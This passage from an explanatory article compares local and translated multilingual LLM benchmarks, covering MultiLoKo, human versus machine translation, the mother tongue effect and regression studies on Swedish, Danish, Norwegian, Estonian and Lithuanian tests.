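| Llama 3.1 405B Chat | 27.7% | 28.8% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9% | 27.2% | 22.6% |
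| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 26.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Chat | 21.7% | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7% | 21.9% | 18.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat version | 10.1% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Using human-translated questions instead of local ones keeps the models in the same order and changes most averages by only a point or two. Large effects in individual languages mostly cancel out in the averages. Assuming that the paper's ranges use the same sign as its averages, GPT-4o scored 22 points higher on translated questions than on local ones in one language and 14 points lower in another. For Gemini, the extremes were 21 points higher and 15 points lower.

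The standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, since each score is based on 250 questions. Even if no language had a real locality effect, the largest of 30 differences could reach about 9 points by chance. Effects of more than 20 points are well beyond that.

The order of the languages also differed between the local and translated questions. When Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages by average score, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. For the three best models individually, the correlations were lower, at 0.54 to 0.65. A team using GPT-4o's scores to find the model's weakest languages would therefore get noticeably different lists from the two tests.

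### The same questions, translated by people and by machine

MultiLoKo compares human and machine translations of the same English questions, so only the translator changes. This comparison is more direct evidence than the EU20 regression.

All 11 models averaged lower on the machine-translated version. Most lost between 3 and 6 points, and Llama 3.1 405B lost the most (5.8). The paper attributes this mainly to poor translations, some of which may have made questions unanswerable. Names are easy to mistranslate. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a translated question that had changed a festival's name from "Rock Basement" to "Rock Cellar". The model answered incorrectly until they restored the name.

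The answer key may also be part of the problem. A model's answer had to match one of the listed answers exactly, and Google Translate presumably translated those answers as well. If it produced an unusual spelling of a person's name, a correct answer with the usual spelling would score zero, even if the question was clear.

Three pairs of neighbouring models changed places: second and third, fifth and sixth, and eighth and ninth. Each of these six models moved by one place, so Spearman's formula gives

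rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 6 / (11 × 120) ≈ 0.97

The effect varied much more across languages. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, models on average did better on the machine-translated version, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on Global MMLU's Yoruba questions. The change for an individual model in a single language ranged from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 10.

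A more recent comparison of human and machine translation had the opposite result. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models fine-tuned to choose between listed options. The models answered the same questions from Belebele and XNLI in English, in the published human translation and in a new LLM translation:

| Test | English | LLM translation | Human translation |
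|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

Scores were higher on the LLM version in all 23 test-language combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In Tamil, the gap between English and translated Belebele shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations stay close to the English and are therefore easier for models than text written by people. They conclude that tests translated by LLMs overstate models' ability in other languages.

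That conclusion treats the human translations as the standard, but both sets of human translations have known weaknesses. XNLI's translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, and the Icelandic Belebele translated the country Turkey as the bird. The LLM may have produced easier text, better text or both. With only one LLM translator and two tests, the study's results can't show which.

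The two results are compatible because the translators and question formats differ. On MultiLoKo, Google Translate worked sentence by sentence, and models had to produce the exact answer. Yukhymenko and colleagues also found that scores rose when better automatic translations replaced older ones. The drop on MultiLoKo therefore probably doesn't predict well how a current LLM translation would affect scores.

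### Asking a local question in English

MultiLoKo also shows how much the language of a question matters when its content stays the same. The paper calls this the mother tongue effect:

mother tongue effect = score on local questions in their own language − score on the same questions in English

For example, if a model correctly answers 35% of the local Turkish questions in Turkish and 29% in English, the effect is +6 points. The effect averaged 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini and 3.1 for GPT-4o. These models are generally stronger in English, so the positive effect suggests that they access local knowledge more easily in the local language, as in the Greek case.

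Formatting problems inflate the effect for some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave long answers in English that the scoring program couldn't parse, which produced a meaningless effect of 24 points, so Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of this analysis. Such problems are unlikely to explain Llama 405B's result, because its prompt included five worked examples and it followed the format well. Differences in how people spell local names in English could still account for part of that result.

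In most of the languages where asking the questions in English didn't lower scores, models did badly in both that language and English. Hindi was the exception, with models doing reasonably well on the Hindi questions in Hindi but better on the same questions in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the models' Hindi is weak. Another likely reason is that people write a great deal about India in English, so models can learn the same facts from English text. Nemotron's much better results in English on IndicQuest-v2 fit this explanation.

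A low score in one language doesn't mean that the model lacks the facts in that language. Of the questions that Gemini answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both. Piratla and colleagues studied this inconsistency in newer models, using facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. GPT-5 answered 64.6% of the questions correctly in the original language and 58.6% in translation.

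Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found that answers in the second language were usually more spread out but centred on the same response. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the correct founding year of an Indian organisation, 1992, in Hindi, but its answers in other languages were scattered around that year. The researchers estimate that for about 90% of the questions, the model could still access the fact in the second language but was less certain of it. This matters for MultiLoKo because a single answer per question can't show whether a model lacks access to a fact or is only less certain of it.

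### Hard questions or a hard language?

Tagalog had the second-highest average score on the local questions, ahead of many languages with far more digital text. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions. Every writer had instructions to write challenging questions, but one may ask for the name of a famous singer's first album and another for the street where it was recorded.

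Asking the local questions in English helps to separate the difficulty of the questions from the difficulty of the language. If Tagalog scored high because the models are good at Tagalog, it should lose that advantage in English. The paper says few languages moved more than a few places in the ranking, and it does not name Tagalog among them, so the Tagalog questions must have been relatively easy in English too. That fits the writers' explanation, but English is also widely used in the Philippines, so models may have seen many of the facts in English.

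Some languages changed rank considerably when models got the questions in English. Bengali rose from 26th to 4th and Hindi from 14th to 5th, so the models evidently knew much of the content but handled the languages less well. Russian fell from 7th to 21st, which suggests that models know many Russian facts mainly through Russian text.

The ranking of languages by score on local questions had a correlation of 0.79 with their ranking on the same questions in English, and 0.78 with their ranking on English questions translated into each language. Changing the language thus altered the ranking about as much as changing the questions did, so a language's local score seems to depend about as much on which questions the writers asked as on how well models handle the language.

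Exact matching adds score differences unrelated to knowledge. The scoring program ignores capitals and punctuation, but the answer must otherwise match one on the list exactly. In Polish, a model asked where someone was born might answer *w Krakowie* ("in Kraków") when the list contains only *Kraków*. Japanese answers often ended in the polite *desu*, which the team had to remove. The team also discovered late that the program didn't strip Urdu punctuation, which had lowered GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores. They noticed such problems when a score looked suspiciously low, so smaller errors could remain in languages that nobody on the team reads.

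Wikipedia also limits the questions to facts considered worth an encyclopedia article, which leaves out the kind of cooking and household knowledge tested in Global PIQA. Developers could raise their models' scores by training more heavily on Wikipedia in the 31 languages. The "local" label is imprecise for languages spoken in many countries, such as Spanish and French, because the team didn't control which country the questions came from.

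### Comparing models and choosing languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be suitable for comparing models, but not for deciding which languages need work. The results support the first claim only for general models whose scores are far apart. The models' average scores range from 2.5% to 34.4%, and any reasonable test should put such different models in roughly the same order. The top three are within half a point of one another, so their identical order on the local and human-translated questions is partly luck. With machine translation, two of the three changed places.

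The format of the models' answers also helped to keep their ranking stable. Qwen's chat version scored 2.5% and its base version (before training as a chatbot) 19.7%, although the two should have learned similar facts. A model that doesn't give short answers will do badly on both local and translated questions. This makes the two rankings more similar, even if the two sets of questions test different knowledge.

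The 11 entries include four versions of Llama 3.1 and two each of Mixtral and Qwen, and none is a specialist model for one language. Krikri gained most on questions about Greece, and a translated test could miss that kind of advantage. The rankings are also averaged over all the languages. Someone choosing a model for Marathi needs the ranking in Marathi, which the paper doesn't report and which 250 questions would show only roughly. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, add that MultiLoKo's comparison is descriptive and, unlike the Nordic and Baltic case below, doesn't control for the models' general strength.

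The 2025 scores are no longer a guide to what models can do. According to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a page with results for three more recent base models, scores on MultiLoKo have risen well above Llama 405B's 34.3%:

| Model | MultiLoKo | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Base | 38.7% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 42.2% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 51.1% | 90.3% |

The translated MMMLU ranks these three models in the same order as MultiLoKo, but this is weak support for using translated tests to rank models, since all three come from one company. The models differ much more on MultiLoKo, where Pro leads V3.2 by 12.4 points, compared with 2.4 on MMMLU. The local content may not be the main reason for the larger differences, because free recall of obscure facts leaves more room for improvement than multiple-choice questions that models already answer well. The page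 gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether the differences between languages have shrunk since 2025, when the best and worst languages were 35 points apart for Gemini and 49 for GPT-4o.

The second part of the conclusion is right that a translated test can lead developers to work on the wrong languages, but so can the local test. Tagalog would seem to need little more work if developers went by local scores, but its score may be high only because its writers asked easy questions. If the translations are equally good across languages, translated questions are better for finding weak language skills, and local questions for finding gaps in local knowledge.

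Asking the local questions in both the original language and English would be more useful than either score alone, and IndQA's English translations allow the same comparison. Bengali's rise to 4th place in English suggests working on the models' Bengali before adding more facts about Bengal. If a language scores badly in both, its questions may just be unusually hard, and testing people without the Wikipedia passage would help to show whether they are.

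## Nordic and Baltic languages: whether a translated test predicts a local one

If a translated test led to the same conclusions about models as a local one, a team could skip writing local questions. MultiLoKo gave some support for this, but it tested only 11 models, most of them far apart in ability. A later study used more models and better controls, in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Its background includes an earlier finding that local tests agree better with user preferences than translated ones do.

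### Agreement with human preferences

The earlier finding comes from the survey by Wu and colleagues. Besides counting benchmarks, they compared the test scores of 30 open-weight models with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These are some of the rank correlations for Chinese:

| Test | Content | Origin | Correlation with human ratings |
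|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School mathematics | Translated | 0.86 |
| ARC | School science | Translated | 0.82 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | Local | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Exam-style questions | Translated | 0.49 |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions | Translated | 0.47 |

CMMLU and MMLU have similar formats, so the gap between them is reasonable evidence for local questions. But Wu and colleagues had a local test in only one of their five languages, and two translated tests agreed with people better than the local one did. What a test is about seems to matter at least as much as where it comes from. With 30 models, the figures are also imprecise. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and from 0.1 to 0.7 for translated MMLU. (The difference is somewhat more certain than this overlap suggests, because the same models took both tests.)

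Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, cite a smaller gap in Korean, with 0.94 for local exams and 0.86 for translated MMLU. They also built seven Estonian tests from local sources and had people compare the answers of 12 models. Scores on the official school exams correlated at 0.86 with the human ratings, but scores on summaries of Estonian radio news correlated at only 0.44, probably because software scored the summaries by word overlap. Building a test from local sources therefore doesn't guarantee that its scores will match users' judgments. They did not run the models on a translated MMLU, so their results don't show whether the exams predicted the ratings better than a translated test would have.

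### Strong models do well on everything

A model that scores well on tests of mathematics usually also scores well on tests of coding, law and Estonian. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of well-known benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

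This effect is stronger when the range of models is wider. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, whatever its questions are about. A high correlation between a translated test and a local one may therefore show only that both separate strong models from weak ones.

The same objection applies to agreement with people. Users tend to prefer generally strong models, so a test that measures general strength well will rank models much as they do, even if its questions have nothing to do with their country. That would explain why translated mathematics did so well in Chinese. CMMLU may also have beaten translated MMLU because it measured general strength better, for example if its questions separated those 30 models more clearly.

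### Seven pairs of tests

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues tried to separate a model's general strength from whatever else a translated test measures. They gave seven local tests to 29 open-weight chat models with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters. They then compared each result with the same model's score on about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into the same language. Most of the translations came from EU20 and contain the errors described earlier.

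| Local test | Language | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Rank correlation with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance and licensing exams (Skolprov) | Swedish | 545 | 14% | 0.89 |
| School exams | Estonian | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 668 | 95% | 0.82 |
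| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | 17% | 0.72 |
| Facts about Sweden (SwedishFacts) | Swedish | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.2 classified the questions as culturally sensitive or not. On a sample of 500, it agreed with the majority of three native-speaking annotators 90.6% of the time. In most of the disagreements, it marked a question as sensitive when the majority did not, so the percentages of sensitive questions may be slightly too high.

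The correlation here is Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than Spearman's for the same rankings. It is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With 29 models there are 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the tests put about 22 pairs in opposite orders, and 0.51 means about 100.

Even at 0.89, two tests can differ on which model is best. The same five models came top on translated MMLU and the Swedish exams, but only one was in the top three on both.

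### What the translated score adds

Thellmann and colleagues then asked whether the translated score helps to predict the local score once two other things about a model are known: its size, and how well it reads the language. For reading, they used the model's score on Belebele. They fitted two formulas to the 29 models:

1. local score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score
2. local score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated score

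These regressions are nested because the second formula contains everything in the first. For each formula, a computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. If the translated score adds nothing useful, d will be near zero and the second formula will predict hardly better than the first.

For the Swedish exams, d was 1.06. If two models of the same size read Swedish equally well and one scores 10 points higher on translated MMLU, the formula predicts that it will score about 10.6 points higher on the Swedish exams.

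The team compared the formulas by R², the share of the variation in the models' local scores that a formula accounts for. Adding a term can never lower R² on the data used to fit the formula, so a small rise may mean nothing. The next table shows the rise in percentage points and as a share of the variation that size and reading left unexplained.

| Local test | Explained by size and reading | Added by translated MMLU | Share of the remainder | Evidence |
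|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish exams | 85.6% | 12.8 | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 89.0% | 7.6 | 69% | Robust |
| Norwegian quiz | 93.4% | 4.1 | 62% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 95.4% | 2.4 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 81.8% | 5.9 | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship | 95.1% | 0.9 | 18% | Marginal |
| Swedish facts | 35.3% | 3.5 | 5% | None |

The number of points added can mislead if we ignore how many were left to explain. Translated MMLU added more for the Swedish facts than for the Estonian exams, but size and reading had left 65 points unexplained for the Swedish facts and fewer than 5 for the exams. The addition for the Swedish facts was also not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

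The team called an improvement robust only if it was statistically significant, held up when they repeatedly resampled the 29 models, and stayed significant when they left out any one of the 17 model families. The Danish result was no longer significant when they left out the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models, and neither was the result for the Estonian part of INCLUDE when they left out Qwen. The Estonian part has only 224 questions, so chance probably affected its scores more than those of the other tests.

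One weakness of the method is that a model's size is only a rough guide to its general strength. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly if one had better training data, and some models use only a small part of their parameters for each word. One Qwen model, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion. The translated score might therefore have helped only because it measures general knowledge better than size does. To check this, the team added each model's score on the English MMLU questions to both formulas. The translated score still made a significant difference in six of the seven pairs. This is the study's best evidence that a translated test can measure something about a model's performance in the language that an English test and a reading test miss.

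### Danish citizenship and Norwegian socks

The Swedish exams are an easy test of whether translated MMLU predicts local results, because MMLU covers much of the same material. Of the 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and another 125 test mathematics and physics. The Estonian exams also contain plenty of material that any country might teach, such as a question about whether identical twins are always the same sex.

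The Norwegian quiz is harder to explain this way. Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues took the questions from more than 500 quizzes by NRK, the national broadcaster (*A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian*, 2025). Native speakers updated references to time and removed questions that needed pictures or sound. One question gives a phrase in a northern dialect, *Æ træng læsta* ("I need *læsta*"), and asks what *læsta* is. The answer is woollen socks, according to *NorEval* (2025), and the other options are friends, reading material, and peace and quiet.

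Translated MMLU predicted the quiz scores well, even though MMLU probably contains no question like this one and GPT-5.2 marked 86% of the quiz as culturally sensitive. The correlation between MMLU and quiz scores was 0.88 on the culturally sensitive questions and 0.82 on the others. It may be slightly higher on the sensitive questions simply because there are many more of them.

The Danish citizenship test has an even higher share of culturally sensitive questions. Adding translated MMLU to the formula helped little here, because the formula already explained 95% of the variation without it. Translated MMLU was still not a poor predictor, since it and the citizenship test ranked about 91% of model pairs in the same order.

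Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translated tests work best when their content overlaps with that of the local test. The two extremes, the Swedish exams and the Swedish facts, fit this conclusion, but the cases in between fit it less clearly. The team could match most of the Swedish and Estonian exam questions to MMLU subjects, but the Norwegian quiz had no subject labels, so its overlap with MMLU is more assumed than measured. The percentage of cultural questions is also a poor guide to how well a translated test works, because the Norwegian quiz and the Danish test have far higher percentages than the Estonian part of INCLUDE but also higher rank correlations.

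### Why the Swedish facts are hard to interpret

The most obvious explanation for the lowest result is that an American exam can't predict knowledge of Swedish radio hosts. For *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (Kunz, 2025), two student assistants wrote the questions and checked each other's work. Most questions are about people who have hosted *Sommar i P1*, a popular radio programme, and the rest are about sports events. One asks what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan race (Husqvarna), and another asks in which singing competition Tusse represented Sweden (Eurovision). The best model Kunz tested answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

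But this is also the only one of the seven tests without answer options, so a model has to recall the answer instead of recognising it, and the scoring is less reliable. Kunz counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected words. Llama 3 8B got credit for correctly describing Sven-Göran Eriksson as a football coach, even though it then listed several teams he had never managed. Long answers have more chances to include the expected words, so the score may partly depend on how much a model writes. Translated MMLU wouldn't predict that effect because its answer options are fixed.

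The team notes that the Swedish facts lie close to the trend across the six multiple-choice tests, where more local content goes with a smaller addition to R². This slightly favours the content explanation, but the trend rests on only six points and is not statistically significant. The MultiLoKo results count against that explanation, because the models ranked in the same order on the local questions as on the human translations when both sets were open-ended.

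There may still be an effect. When the team included English MMLU in the formulas, the interval for d was entirely above zero, although the test result was still not significant (p = 0.09).

One way to check would be to write a multiple-choice version of the same Swedish questions. If translated MMLU predicted scores on that version much better, the difference in format would largely explain the weak prediction. Another would be to remove the answer options from the translated MMLU questions that make sense without them, then see whether those scores predict scores on the Swedish questions any better.

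### Predicting a score and measuring an ability

Even if the Norwegian result holds for all current models, translated MMLU may not measure what the quiz measures. On the Danish test, a model's size and reading score explain 95% of the variation in citizenship scores, but a parameter count is not a measure of how much Danish history a model knows. Larger models tend to have learned more about everything, including Danish history.

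The distinction matters when a developer changes one ability without the others. For example, a company might train its model on Norwegian economics and law textbooks and raise the model's score on translated MMLU by 5 points, while its size and reading score stay the same. In the Norwegian formula d is 0.46, so the predicted gain on the quiz is about 2.3 points. But the textbooks don't cover *læsta*, so the model may not gain anything on the quiz. The formula describes how abilities varied together in 29 existing models, and the new training has broken that pattern.

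Training on local text can improve a model's knowledge of local facts. In Kunz's tests, a version of Llama 3 8B that AI Sweden had trained further on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish text scored 23.1% on the Swedish facts, compared with 19.9% for the original. Gemma 3 27B, a model three times its size, scored only slightly higher, at 25.0%. A translated American exam could easily fail to show this kind of improvement.

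Son, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *KMMLU*, found a possible example in Korean exams. GPT-4 had the best overall score of the models they tested, but HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, beat it on Korean history by 44% to 35%. Some subjects have only 100 questions, few enough that a 9-point gap could be due to chance. Those models are also long out of date.

How often predictions fail in this way depends on why models' abilities are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers happen to improve at the same time. Existing scores would look much the same in either case. Translated MMLU should remain a good predictor of local scores if there is one underlying ability, but if there are many, it will work only as long as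 developers keep working on local knowledge as well as the subjects in MMLU.

A translated test can help a team judge which of several general models will probably do better on a Norwegian quiz, but the team needs questions about northern dialects to find out whether a particular model understands them.

### Twenty-nine models, five languages

The regression uses only 29 models, and several come from the same family and probably share training data, so they count for less than 29 independent cases. Size, reading and translated MMLU also rise together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The Swedish exams gave the clearest result, but the 95% interval for the 12.8 added points still runs from 3.8 to 25.3. For the Swedish facts, the interval for the rank correlation runs from 0.25 to 0.74, so the true value could be nearly as high as for some of the multiple-choice tests.

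The selection of models also raises every correlation, because seven of the 29 have fewer than 2 billion parameters and are likely to score near the bottom of any knowledge test. The study included none of the leading closed models. Those are much closer together in ability, and the study provides little evidence of how well a translated test would help someone choose between two of them.

Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian all use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of digital text for their number of speakers. DeepL's translations have many errors, but evidently not enough to stop the translated test from predicting the local one in most of these comparisons. In Tamil or Yoruba, poor translations could make the translated test a worse predictor. But models may also differ so much in their basic grasp of Yoruba that any two Yoruba tests would rank them in nearly the same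 order, whatever the questions were about. The rank correlation could then be even higher than in Swedish and show even less about local knowledge.

Much of the material for a direct test already exists. INCLUDE-2.0 has exam questions in Yoruba, MILU has them in Tamil, and the professional Yoruba translation of MMLU could serve as the translated test. Researchers could fit the same two formulas to results from these tests, but they would first need to check the local answer keys, since errors in the keys would make any translated test look like a poor predictor.
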